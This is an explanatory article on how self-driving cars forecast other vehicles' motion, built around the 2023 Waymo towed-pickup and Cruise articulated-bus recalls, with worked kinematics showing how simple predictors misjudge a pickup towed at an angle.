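# How self-driving cars predict the motion of towed, articulated and oddly oriented vehicles

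## How a self-driving car predicts where other vehicles will go

Motion prediction is the part of a self-driving car's software that forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The car needs a forecast because it cannot stop or swerve instantly. At 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres every second, and a gap that is free now may be filled by another vehicle before the car arrives. Most vehicles are fairly easy to forecast because they move the way they face, keep their shape and follow the road. Vehicles that break these patterns are harder to forecast. A car on a tow truck's hook, for example, may travel tail first. An articulated vehicle, such as a bendy bus or a tractor with a trailer, has two or more rigid sections joined at a pivot, so its shape changes when it bends.

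### From sensor data to a driving decision

Classical self-driving software deals with other vehicles in four successive stages: detection, tracking, motion prediction and planning. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice of building these stages separately to the DARPA Grand Challenges, the robot-car races that began in 2004.

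Detection uses camera images, radar echoes and lidar data from a single moment. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. A neural network uses the points that fall on the hatchback's tail and near side to estimate a bounding box, a rectangular block that represents the car's position, size and heading (the direction its front faces). The network also assigns a category, here "vehicle".

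Tracking links these boxes over time. If the box is one metre further down the road a tenth of a second later, and the tracker matches both boxes to the same car, it can calculate the car's speed, 10 metres per second, and its direction of travel. Trackers commonly use a Kalman filter, which projects the object's previous state forward and takes a weighted average of that projection and the new detection. The tracker then passes on each object's past positions and headings, size, category and current velocity. Heading comes mainly from the object's shape at one moment, while direction of travel comes from its change of position, though the two agree for nearly every car on the road.

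Motion prediction uses the past motion of the hatchback and everything around it, and usually a detailed map. If the hatchback's lane allows it to go straight or turn left, its past motion is consistent with both until the driver signals or starts to turn. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) uses such a lane to explain why a predictor should return several paths with a probability for each. The self-driving car's planner then rules out courses that risk a collision with a vehicle on those paths and picks a safe one from the rest.

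Each stage works from the summary it receives. If detection gets the hatchback's heading wrong, a conventional predictor has no lidar points to check it against. In *MC-DeTra*, Diuzhev and Yudin (2026) call the chain lossy because the predictor lacks the sensor context that the detector had, and errors in detection and tracking compound in later stages.

### The prediction task in numbers

Much published research uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo. The data come from 574 hours of driving in six US cities, according to *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021). The dataset records each tracked object's velocity and box (centre, heading, length, width and height) ten times a second. In the task described on Waymo's *Motion Prediction* page, a predictor receives a map and one second of history,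 and must forecast the next eight seconds for up to eight objects. It may offer six paths per object, each with a confidence score. *MotionLM* (2023) reports that the dataset contains 1.1 million of these nine-second examples. The lengths of the history and forecast are conventions, and Argoverse 2, another widely used dataset, has five seconds of history and a six-second forecast, according to *Scaling Motion Forecasting Models with Ensemble Distillation* (2024).

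Two error measures recur throughout this research. For one object, with true position $\hat{s}_t$ at time step $t$ and predicted position $s_t^k$ on path $k$, they are

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t^k \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_k \lVert \hat{s}_T - s_T^k \rVert.$$

In words, minADE is the average distance between the true path and the best predicted one, and minFDE is the distance at the final moment, again for the best path. Suppose the hatchback drives straight on at 10 metres per second, so that after one, two and three seconds it is 10, 20 and 30 metres along its lane. A predictor has offered three paths, with positions in metres along the lane and to the side of it:

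| Predicted path | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Errors (m) | Average error (m) | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, a little slow | (9, 0) | (18, 0) | (27, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Brakes, then speeds up | (7, 0) | (17, 0) | (28.5, 0) | 3, 3, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Turns left | (8, 0) | (14, 8) | (18, 16) | 2, 10, 20 | 10.7 | 20.0 |

The minADE is 2.0 metres, from the first path, and the minFDE is 1.5 metres, from the second. Neither score takes the probabilities into account. Both would be unchanged if the predictor had given the left turn a probability of 90 per cent, although a planner relying on that forecast would have prepared for the wrong event. Ettinger and colleagues also criticise minADE for ignoring probabilities, and add that it improves automatically as a model offers more paths.

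On their test, a baseline that simply extends each vehicle's current velocity has an average error of 11.0 metres over eight seconds, against 1.34 metres for their best learned model. The comparison somewhat favours the learned model, because it makes six guesses to the baseline's one and the test is weighted towards vehicles that turn or change speed. The inputs are also more accurate than those available to a car on the road, because an offline system produced the dataset's boxes from whole recordings, including what happened after each moment. Wang and colleagues regard such near-perfect inputs as a general weakness of prediction benchmarks.

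### The regularities behind a forecast

A predictor can forecast eight seconds of motion from one second of history because traffic follows regular patterns. Vehicles move front first along their long axis, as single rigid bodies with familiar outlines, and mostly stay within lanes. The predictor can learn these patterns from examples, or its designers can build them in.

Tyres roll easily forwards but resist sliding sideways, so vehicles move along their long axis. Engineers often simplify a car to a "bicycle model", which has one steerable front wheel and one fixed rear wheel. Its only controls are steering and acceleration, and with the steering straight it can move only along the line it is pointing. The model is accurate as long as nothing skids, and *Imagining The Road Ahead* (2021) reports that it described the vehicle paths recorded in one public dataset almost perfectly.

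Some predictors have equations of vehicle motion built in. In *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019), the network outputs a steering angle and an acceleration for each future step, and a fixed layer of equations turns them into positions. *TPK* (Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea with separate equations for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. On the Argoverse 2 dataset, this removed physically impossible paths but slightly reduced accuracy. The trade-off is a good one for vehicles that steer themselves, which excludes a vehicle being towed on a hook.

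Heading also affects the coordinates a predictor uses. Many predictors shift and rotate the whole scene so that the vehicle being predicted sits at the origin and faces a standard direction. *FutureNet-LOF* (2024) credits this step with more stable training and good accuracy. However, an error in the vehicle's heading rotates everything else in the scene. If detection mistakes the back of a vehicle for its front, the road that the vehicle is about to use lies behind it in the predictor's coordinates.

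The training objective is a third way to build in the rule that vehicles move in the direction they face. Diuzhev and Yudin add a penalty of one minus the cosine of the angle between a moving vehicle's estimated heading and its predicted motion. The penalty is zero when the two agree, about 0.13 when they differ by 30 degrees, and 2 when they are opposite, so it penalises a correct forecast for a car that really is moving backwards. At the chosen weight, it contributes only about 0.02 per cent as much to the training signal as the forecast error does, and larger weights made the forecasts worse. The penalty matters here mainly as a sign of how natural the rule seems to people who design predictors.

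The scoring of predictions can also assume that a vehicle faces the way it moves. One measure defined by Ettinger and colleagues counts how often a predicted vehicle would overlap another object, and it infers the vehicle's future heading from its direction of movement. This does not affect the result for a vehicle reversing in a straight line, because a rectangle covers the same ground whichever end is in front. If a vehicle moves at an angle to its body, however, the measure checks the wrong patch of road. The same researchers average another score, which takes confidence into account, over eight shapes of path, from straight to U-turn, so that common manoeuvres do not outweigh rare ones. These categories do not include the angle between a vehicle's body and its path.

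The data format treats each vehicle as a rigid body because it gives each object one box with one heading. Lanes come from the map, and they make predictions much more accurate. Ettinger and colleagues' simplest learned model had a minADE of 2.63 metres for vehicles when it used only the past second of motion, and 1.54 metres when it also used the road layout.

### Separate stages or one network

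By 2026, a chain of separately built stages is no longer the only or the fashionable design. Wang and colleagues contrast it with two alternatives. A monolithic system uses one network, trained to turn sensor data into a driving plan without explicitly forecasting where other vehicles will go. An end-to-end modular system keeps distinct stages but trains them together, so that correcting errors in the final plan also adjusts detection and prediction. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the carmaker Rivian and a partnership of Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA as moving towards jointly trained designs.

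Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into explicit objects and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. A second component, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a "world decoder" that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path, which a separate onboard layer checks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for fewer and larger models but still rejects a single black box. Tesla and the British company Wayve present their systems as single networks. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that the real differences may be smaller than any of the companies admit. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous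 Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that many systems labeled "end-to-end" retain structured intermediate steps.

Merging the stages could make predictions for unusual vehicles better or worse. An embedding can hold details that a box leaves out, such as a tow bar between two vehicles. But a merged network learns from the same traffic, in which nearly everything moves front first. If it has no explicit heading to inspect, engineers will also find it harder to tell which step went wrong. Neither of Waymo's two accounts describes what the decoder does when a vehicle's heading differs from its direction of travel.

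### Four kinds of unusual object

It helps to sort unusual objects by the regularity they break, because the remedies differ.

Some vehicles have a rare shape. A van with a ladder sticking out two metres behind it moves like any other van, but a bounding box of normal van size leaves out the ladder, and one stretched to include the ladder puts the vehicle's centre in the wrong place.

Other vehicles are unusual because they are made of linked bodies. A car towing a caravan is two rigid bodies with one driver. A predictor that treats them as two independent vehicles can forecast that the car will turn into a side street while the caravan carries straight on. Articulated buses are also made of linked bodies, including the one that a Cruise robotaxi ran into in 2023.

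Vehicles occasionally move in a direction other than the one they face. A car backing out of a driveway does this slowly and briefly, but a car towed by its rear wheels travels backward for miles at the speed of traffic.

Finally, an object may not fit any category. A ride-on mower on a village street is neither a car nor a cyclist, and the prediction task in the Waymo dataset covers only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Abdel Madjid and colleagues point out that when a predictor applies different rules of motion to each category, a wrong label from the detector makes it apply the wrong rules.

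A vehicle can be both towed and oddly oriented. For example, the pickup that two Waymo cars struck in December 2023 was being towed backwards at an angle.

Engineers call such cases the long tail. Each kind of object or event is rare, but together they turn up regularly. Waymo writes of meeting "one in a million" events every week. Its fleet drives millions of miles a week, so something that happens once in a million miles will happen to it several times a month. Average scores reveal little about errors on rare cases, because common cases dominate the average. Diuzhev and Yudin note that stationary vehicles, which are trivial to forecast, make overall results look better than the results for moving traffic. A large dataset doesn't guarantee examples to learn from either. If the 574 hours of the Waymo dataset were a random sample of driving, they would more likely than not contain no instance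 of something that a car meets once in a thousand hours.

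## What went wrong with the towed pickup and the articulated bus

Most of what outsiders know about the two collisions comes from recall reports. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires the report to cover the products concerned, the defect, the risk, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. A recall of driving software can be done without returning cars to a workshop. Waymo and Cruise, which was then General Motors' robotaxi company, had both updated all their affected cars before they filed their reports.

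NHTSA requires companies that run automated vehicles to file separate crash reports, which add times and speeds. These reports are also the companies' own accounts, and NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), warns that entries may be incomplete or unverified.

### The pickup in Phoenix

At 11:25 local time (10:25 Pacific) on 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car was heading south in Phoenix in clear weather. It was in the left of two lanes, next to a central lane that drivers going either way share for left turns. A tow truck was pulling a pickup straight along that turn lane, which Waymo calls improper. The pickup faced backwards and sat at an angle, partly in the Waymo car's lane. The car came up from behind and struck the pickup with its front left side. Waymo's *Report 30270-7013* (2024) gives the car's speed as 35 mph (56 km/h).

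The tow truck drove on, and another Waymo car soon struck the same pickup. Waymo's *Report 30270-6878* (2023) gives the time of this impact as 10:27, although its narrative puts "several minutes" between the two impacts. The second car was also in the left lane beside a centre turn lane, but it was heading east, at 23 mph, towards an intersection, so the tow truck had changed direction since the first impact. The pickup still stuck out into the next lane, whereas a trailer that swings wide in a bend normally falls back into line. Neither Waymo car had riders, and nobody was hurt.

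The speeds in the crash reports are those of the Waymo cars, and the closing speeds were much lower. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes both impacts as contacts between vehicles going the same way at low relative speed. If the tow truck had been doing 30 mph and the southbound car 35, the car would have gained about 2.2 metres on it every second and taken nine seconds to close a 20-metre gap. Waymo has not published the actual figures, but unless something blocked the view or the vehicles had only just met, the car probably had several seconds of good sensor data on the pickup. The fault is therefore more likely to have been a wrong forecast that new data failed to correct than late detection of the pickup.

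Waymo told the Phoenix police and Arizona's Department of Public Safety about the collisions the same day, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), and raised them with NHTSA on 15 December. It began installing new software on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024. Waymo held further talks with NHTSA on 20 December, 17 January, 5 February and 7 February. Its Safety Board decided to file a recall on 7 February (the report prints the year as 2023, evidently a mistake).

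The recall covers 444 driving systems. Waymo counts all of them as defective because they ran the old software. The original report is dated 13 February. The next day, NHTSA asked in *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024) for an amended version that would identify the faulty component and explain how Waymo had determined which systems to include. Waymo's amendment of 16 February names the component as the "5th Generation ADS", meaning the whole automated driving system, with software older than the 20 December release. It does not identify which module failed.

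### The bus in San Francisco

The Cruise collision happened nearly nine months earlier, on 23 March 2023, on Haight Street, according to a separate report that Cruise made to California (Claims Journal, 2023). An articulated city bus pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car initially perceived both sections of the bus, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section blocked the car's view of the front one. When the bus slowed to a stop, the car braked too late and ran into the back of it at about 10 mph. The collision damaged the car's front fender and injured nobody.

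Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the software's error in more detail than Waymo's filing does. The software treated the hidden front section of the bus as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would move with it, even while the rear section was slowing down in plain view. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* adds that the car had recognised the bus as a vehicle that could bend, so it forecast a path for the front section and predicted that the rear section would follow it.

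Cruise gives no distances and no speeds for the approach, but invented figures show how small a delay can produce such an impact. A car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres behind a bus that is moving at 5. The bus brakes and stops within 5 metres, which leaves the car 25 metres. Braking firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to stop, so it must begin within 1.5 seconds of the moment when the bus starts to slow. If it begins after 1.7 seconds, it has only 8 metres left, and it hits the bus at

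$$v = \sqrt{10^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 8} \approx 4.5 \text{ metres per second},$$

or about 10 mph. A fifth of a second separates a safe stop from an impact at the speed that Cruise reported. The wrong forecast on Haight Street may have lasted much longer than that, but the impact speed alone cannot settle the matter.

Cruise traced the fault to software released on 12 January 2023 and installed a fix in all its cars on 25 March, two days after the collision. It decided on 29 March to file a report and submitted it on 3 April. The report covered 300 driving systems.

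### Reading the filings for the assumption that failed

The description of a defect in a filing normally gives a set of conditions and the wrong behaviour that follows from them. The conditions are more useful for diagnosis. Each one is a departure from ordinary traffic, so its opposite is something that usually holds and that the software may have relied on. The right-hand column below lists these opposites for both filings. They are an interpretation, since the companies state only the conditions.

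| Company | Condition for the error | What usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The rearmost axle of the towed vehicle has a significant steer angle | The last wheels in a tow point straight along the body |
| Waymo | The towed vehicle stays at an angle to the towing vehicle | The two line up again after a bend |
| Waymo | The towed vehicle persistently fails to track behind the towing vehicle | A towed vehicle keeps to the tow truck's lane |
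| Cruise | The car at first perceives both sections of an articulated vehicle | Knowing about both sections improves the forecast |
| Cruise | The rear section then completely blocks the view of the front section | Fresh sensor data soon correct a wrong forecast |
| Cruise | The vehicle slows down close to the car within a few seconds | A vehicle that has just pulled out keeps going |

Waymo's account of the events mentions that the pickup faced backwards, but its definition of the defect does not. A pickup towed backwards in a straight line behind the truck would not meet that definition. So Waymo attributes the problem to the lasting angle between the pickup and the truck, even though a vehicle travelling tail-first also breaks the rule that vehicles move the way they face. Its public explanation describes a "persistent orientation mismatch" of the combination, which agrees with this reading.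 The angle lasted because the wheels at the trailing end, presumably the pickup's own front wheels, were turned to one side and kept steering it out of line.

The definition also omits the turn lane. A predictor that relies on a map might predict that a truck in that lane will slow down and turn left, taking the pickup out of the Waymo car's way. Waymo calls the truck's use of the lane improper but does not say whether it affected the forecast.

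At least two errors would fit Waymo's wording. The software may have recognised a tow and expected the pickup to swing back into line behind the truck. Or it may have treated the pickup as an independent vehicle that would drive off along its own axis. Either forecast could have wrongly shown the pickup leaving the lane. Waymo's repeated references to the towing vehicle make the first error somewhat more likely, since the truck's position would be irrelevant to software that ignored it. This is weak evidence, because Waymo's staff may have mentioned the truck only to make the scene clear to readers.

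Waymo says its system incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion, but the error could have begun earlier, with a wrong heading from the detector. In that case, Waymo could have truthfully described the result as a wrong prediction.

Cruise's account is more specific. Its software correctly treated the bus as two joined sections that move together, but this made the forecast worse. A simpler predictor that followed only the visible rear section would have registered the braking directly. If the rear of a bus is stopping, the front must be stopping too. Cruise's software apparently predicted the rear's motion from an estimate of the front's, without using the rear's observed braking to correct that estimate.

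The "few seconds" in Cruise's conditions probably reflect how long the system kept relying on its memory of the hidden section. Trackers commonly keep an object in memory for a short time after the sensors stop detecting it, because a cyclist who passes behind a van is still there. Cruise does not say how long its system did so.

Summaries of a recall tend to omit the conditions under which the fault occurs. NHTSA's letter to Waymo describes the defect only as software that may mispredict "a towed vehicle", without mentioning an angle. Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck* says the cars hit the truck, whereas Waymo reported contact with the pickup. Someone designing a test from either summary could use an ordinary, well-aligned tow, and the car could pass despite having the fault.

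### A lasting angle and a hidden section

The two failures call for different corrections. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that its cars in Phoenix lacked a view of the pickup. The pickup stayed at an angle throughout the tow, so observing it for longer would have helped only if the software could revise its forecast to keep the pickup at that angle. In San Francisco, the dangerous period was short. The forecast would have become correct once the system stopped treating the bus's front section as moving or gave more weight to the rear section.

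The towed pickup was also a more unusual sight than the bus. Waymo stresses that someone was towing the pickup improperly, whereas Cruise called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". Cruise's cars met such buses every day. An engineer looking for similar cases would have plenty of recorded encounters with articulated buses to search, but might find no recordings of pickups towed backwards with their wheels turned.

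In both cases, the software may have relied too heavily on an expectation about how joined vehicles move. Cruise says its car reacted to the predicted actions of the front of the bus instead of the actual actions of the rear. If Waymo's software expected the pickup to line up behind the tow truck, it made a similar mistake, relying on how towed vehicles usually move instead of the motion in its sensor data. Waymo's filing is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it.

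### What the companies left out

NHTSA's standard form has a field for the cause of the defect. That field contains "NR", for "not reported", in both Waymo's report and the version of Cruise's filing on that form, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). When NHTSA wrote to Waymo asking for amendments, it did not ask for the cause.

Neither company says what type of prediction model it used, or whether the model was learned from data, written as rules or a mixture of both. Neither gives the path its car predicted, the probability assigned to that path, or any alternative paths available to its planner. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the predictor missed what actually happened or included it with too low a probability. The first problem would require a better model of motion, while the second might require only better probabilities or a planner that gives more weight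 to unlikely dangers.

Waymo also leaves out the angle of the pickup, the speed of the tow truck and how long its cars had the pickup in view. It does not say whether either car braked or steered before the impact, or when the fault entered its software. The production dates in the filing begin on 17 March 2022, but they define which systems were recalled, and the fault could be older or newer than many of those systems. Cruise ties its fault to the release of 12 January 2023, which shows that a software change introduced the problem. The change may have been meant to improve forecasts for articulated vehicles, though Cruise does not say so.

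Both filings say almost nothing about how the software was fixed. Waymo writes that a new release contained the remedy, and Cruise that the updated software "is a new release". Cruise took two days, which is little time to collect examples, retrain a large network and test it thoroughly, so a narrower change seems more likely, perhaps a partial return to the earlier behaviour or a limit on how far a hidden section may influence a visible one. Waymo took nine days to begin its update and another 23 to complete it, which doesn't indicate what kind of change it made.

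Both companies say they tested their corrections, and Cruise says its tests indicated that the same problem would not recur. Neither published the number of test scenes or the results. When NHTSA closed a later investigation, it recorded that Cruise had ceased operations and that no version of its driving software remained on public roads, so outsiders can no longer observe how Cruise's correction performs in traffic.

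### Rare, minor and still a recall

Waymo calls encounters with such a tow "exceptionally rare" and both collisions low in severity. Its driving record gives the rarity claim some support. By the time it filed, its cars had driven over 10 million miles without a human driver, and it reported two collisions of this kind, both with the same pickup on the same morning. But Waymo doesn't estimate how often its cars meet towed vehicles at a lasting angle. Its claim also doesn't address how likely a collision is once a car meets one, and in both encounters it describes, the car hit the pickup.

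Cruise's case was rare in a different sense. Its cars met articulated buses daily, and the company says extensive simulation showed that a collision was extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions. It also points to over a million driverless miles with no other collision from this cause. That figure overstates the relevant record, because the faulty software had existed for only 70 days when the car hit the bus, and miles driven before 12 January 2023 can't be used to judge how often the fault caused trouble.

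The absence of injuries and the low closing speeds support Waymo's description of the severity. However, Waymo had to file the crash report on the eastbound car within five days because the crash left a vehicle needing a tow. This was presumably the Waymo car, as the pickup was already on a hook. The outcome was mild because all the vehicles were moving in the same direction at similar speeds. If the tow truck had been braking for a junction, a car with the same wrong forecast could have hit the pickup much harder.

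A rare fault can still count as a defect under US law. In guidance on automated vehicles, NHTSA (2016) states that software counts as vehicle equipment and that a defect can exist without any engineering explanation of its cause. The number of failures need only be more than trivial, although their rate and severity are also considered. The risk must also be unreasonable, which generally means that the defect is likely to lead to a non-negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths. If the hazard is serious enough, even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries can be too many. Waymo's Safety Board judged that the circumstances before the company's update warranted a report, although Waymo could have argued that an unusual tow and two light impacts fell below this threshold and that the update had removed the future risk.

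Both companies described their recalls as voluntary. NHTSA ordered neither, but a manufacturer that decides it has a safety defect is legally required to report it. Waymo acknowledged this duty in its filing by referring to its "notification obligations", while Cruise wrote of an "abundance of caution" and a wish to be transparent. Cruise made its decision six days after its collision. Waymo took 58 days, during which it discussed the case with NHTSA on five dates and says it carefully considered the points the regulator raised. Waymo does not say what those points were, so it is hard to tell how much NHTSA influenced its decision to file.

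Waymo's crash reports also bear on the rarity argument. For both collisions, Waymo reported that the car was within its operational design domain, the set of roads and conditions for which the company designed the system to drive itself.

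## Working out how a towed vehicle moves and what simple predictors expect

In its recall report on the Phoenix collisions, Waymo links the pickup's lasting angle to a steer angle on its rearmost axle. Geometry explains how turned wheels can hold a vehicle out of line throughout a tow, assuming that a wheel rolls the way it points and does not slide sideways. Engineers call this assumption the no-sideslip condition. It leads to an equation for the motion of a towed body, which gives a true path to compare with the forecasts of simple predictors.

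### The towing equation

Suppose a tow truck drives along a straight road at speed $v$, with a pickup hanging from a hitch that acts as a pivot and moves straight ahead with the truck. Only the pickup's trailing wheels touch the road, at a distance $L$ behind the hitch. The line from the trailing axle to the hitch gives the direction of the pickup's body. Let $\psi$ be the angle between the direction of travel and this line, and let $\delta$ be the angle between this line and the trailing wheels. Both angles are positive anticlockwise when seen from above, and $\psi = 0$ when the pickup is in line with the truck.

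The trailing axle moves in two ways at once. It travels forward with the hitch at speed $v$, and it swings around the hitch at speed $L\dot\psi$, where $\dot\psi$ is the rate at which $\psi$ changes. The wheels point at an angle $\psi + \delta$ to the road. The forward motion therefore has a component $v\sin(\psi+\delta)$ across the wheels, and the swing has a component $L\dot\psi\cos\delta$ across them. If the wheels don't slide, these must cancel:

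$$v\sin(\psi+\delta) + L\dot\psi\cos\delta = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \dot\psi = -\frac{v\sin(\psi+\delta)}{L\cos\delta}.$$

*A predictive path-following controller for multi-steered articulated vehicles* (Ljungqvist and Axehill, 2019) gives a general version for a truck with any number of trailers, some with steerable wheels. Its formula has an extra term for a hitch mounted behind the truck's rear axle. That term is proportional to the truck's turn rate, so on a straight road it is zero and the formula reduces to the equation above.

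If the trailing wheels point straight along the body, $\delta$ is zero and the equation becomes $\dot\psi = -(v/L)\sin\psi$. The minus sign means that any angle shrinks, which is why an ordinary trailer straightens out behind the truck after a bend. With $L$ at 3.7 metres, a body that starts 20 degrees out of line is only 1.4 degrees out after the truck has driven 10 metres. Ljungqvist, Evestedt and colleagues (2019) point out in *A path planning and path-following control framework for a general 2-trailer* that the path in such a model depends on the distance driven, not the speed. The body takes one second to straighten that far at 10 metres per second, but at 3 metres per second it is still about 9 degrees out after a second.

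When the wheels are turned, the rate $\dot\psi$ reaches zero at $\psi = -\delta$, where the body points to one side of the road by the same angle that the wheels turn back the other way. The wheels then point straight down the road and roll freely, while the body stays at an angle. If a bump knocks the body away from this angle, it swings back. According to the equation, even a pickup that starts perfectly in line will be 19 degrees out of line after 10 metres if its wheels are turned by 20 degrees.

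All this holds for a truck driving forward. When the truck reverses, $v$ changes sign and small deviations grow until the vehicles fold together, or jackknife.

An outside observer cannot easily measure $\delta$, but does not need to. If the truck has driven straight for 10 metres and the angle has not shrunk, something is holding the body there, and the best forecast is that the angle will persist. The length $L$ also matters less than one might expect. In *Hybrid Machine Learning for Articulation Angle Estimation of Truck-Semitrailer Combinations*, Zhang, Boettcher and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of equation to estimate a trailer's angle from inside the truck, and warn that a wrong hitch-to-axle length can cause large errors. But length affects only how quickly the body settles, not the angle at which it settles.

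The no-sideslip condition is an approximation. Ljungqvist, Evestedt and colleagues expect it to hold for their truck because they drive it slowly. *An Iterative Algorithm to Symbolically Derive Generalized n-Trailer Vehicle Kinematics* (2025) reports that such models become less realistic when tyres slip strongly, and that friction in the joint also makes their predictions less accurate. At road speed, then, the equation describes the swing only roughly. It should be more accurate once the pickup has settled, because wheels rolling straight ahead need little sideways grip.

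### A pickup that sticks out into the next lane

Suppose the truck drives at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) in the middle of its lane. It has lifted the pickup by the rear, so the pickup travels backwards on its own front wheels, 3.7 metres behind the hitch. Those wheels are turned by 20 degrees. The bodywork extends 1 metre beyond them and the pickup is 2 metres wide. The body settles at 20 degrees to the road, and its far corner rides at a distance from the tow line of

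$$(3.7 + 1)\sin 20^\circ + 1 \times \cos 20^\circ \approx 1.61 + 0.94 = 2.55 \text{ metres}.$$

If lanes are 3.6 metres wide, the edge of the truck's lane is 1.8 metres from the tow line, so the corner is 0.75 metres into the next lane. A pickup in line with the truck would have stayed 0.8 metres inside its own lane.

A car 2 metres wide, centred in the next lane, has 0.8 metres free on each side. It would clear the corner by 5 centimetres, but a car slightly closer to the pickup would hit it. To avoid the corner safely, the car must move over or stay behind, and its planner will do neither unless the forecast shows the corner in the lane.

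The pickup's front is at the trailing end, so its heading differs from its direction of travel by 160 degrees.

### What the bicycle model rules out

The bicycle model applies the no-sideslip condition to a car's steerable front wheel and fixed rear wheel. For a vehicle with heading $\theta$, speed $v$, wheelbase $L$ and steering angle $\gamma$, the position $(x, y)$ of the rear axle and the heading change as

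$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v\tan\gamma}{L}.$$

*Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost et al., 2026) explains that the rear wheel cannot slip, so the velocity of the rear axle always points along the heading. Other parts of the car can move at an angle to the heading, but only in a turn. Halfway between the axles, the angle $\beta$ between velocity and heading satisfies $\tan\beta = \tfrac12\tan\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the steering angle, so $\beta$ is zero when the steering is straight.

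In this model, a vehicle whose middle moves at an angle to its axis must be turning. The towed pickup moves at 20 degrees to its axis without turning, so no combination of speed and steering reproduces its motion. This is because the model relies on the grip of the rear wheels, which the tow truck has lifted off the road.

The model fits ordinary cars well. In *Imagining The Road Ahead*, adjusting one length per vehicle was enough for the near-perfect match. Rothenhäusler and colleagues list Nocturne, Waymax and GPUDrive as widely used driving simulators that move their vehicles with this model. A standard vehicle in such a simulator cannot move the way the towed pickup does.

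### Four forecasts for the same pickup

The table gives four simple predictors' forecasts of where the pickup's centre will be in three seconds. All the sideways shifts are away from the next lane. The example illustrates errors a predictor could make and is not a reconstruction of the software in the Phoenix cars, whose prediction method Waymo has not disclosed.

| Forecast | Position after 3 s | Error | Next lane |
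|---|---|---|---|
| True motion | 30 m ahead | none | Corner stays 0.75 m inside it |
| Constant velocity | 30 m ahead | none | Corner stays 0.75 m inside it |
| Motion along the body's axis | 28.2 m ahead, 10.3 m sideways | 10.4 m | Looks clear after 0.2 s |
| Bicycle model, seen as a reversing car | 26.5 m ahead, 9.6 m sideways | 10.3 m | Looks clear after 0.2 s |
| Lane following | 30 m ahead, 0.6 m sideways | 0.6 m | Looks clear once the box lines up with the lane |

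Constant velocity is the crudest method and the only one that gets this case right. It extends the tracked velocity in a straight line, regardless of which way the vehicle faces. The bounding box must also keep its angle, but some predictors forecast only positions and then turn the box to face along the path. Such a predictor would place the pickup's centre with zero error but draw its side 1.63 metres from the tow line, 17 centimetres short of the next lane, so that lane would wrongly look free.

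A predictor that moves the pickup along its body's axis makes a much larger mistake. The trailing end is in the next lane and the leading end is on the tow line, so the axis points out of the next lane and across the truck's lane. In this predictor's forecast, a pickup towed at 10 metres per second slides sideways at 3.4 metres per second, and the corner leaves the next lane almost at once. New sensor data, arriving ten times a second, would show that the forecast was wrong, but a predictor with this rule built in would repeat the mistake each time.

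Such a rule is easy to write by accident. The simulator highway-env has a function that predicts a vehicle's path at constant speed. According to Farama's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*, one setting copies the vehicle, sets its steering and acceleration to zero and steps the vehicle model forward. This is harmless for the simulator's own cars, but for the towed pickup it would predict motion along the pickup's axis. If the software also treated speed as always positive, it would predict that the pickup moves in the direction it faces, back towards the following car and across that car's lane. The car would probably brake hard unnecessarily.

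The bicycle model can describe the pickup's motion in two ways, both wrong. Fitting it to the steady heading gives a car reversing with straight steering at 9.4 metres per second, the part of the velocity along the pickup's axis. The remaining 3.4 metres per second of sideways motion must then be treated as measurement error. This fit produces the figures in the table. Fitting the model to the direction of travel instead gives front wheels turned by 36 degrees and a circular path with a radius of 5.4 metres. The pickup would complete most of the circle in three seconds, with a sideways acceleration nearly twice that of gravity.

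Lane following gives the most deceptive forecast. According to its documentation, the *map_based_prediction* module in Autoware, an open-source driving system, assigns a vehicle to a lane if the vehicle's centre lies inside the lane and its direction is close enough to the lane's. The towed pickup's centre is 0.63 metres from the tow line, so it lies in the truck's lane. The angle test also accepts vehicles that face almost the opposite way, so the pickup, at 160 degrees, counts as only 20 degrees off. If the threshold is wider than that, the module predicts that the pickup will follow the lane at constant speed, which on a straight road gives the right speed and direction.

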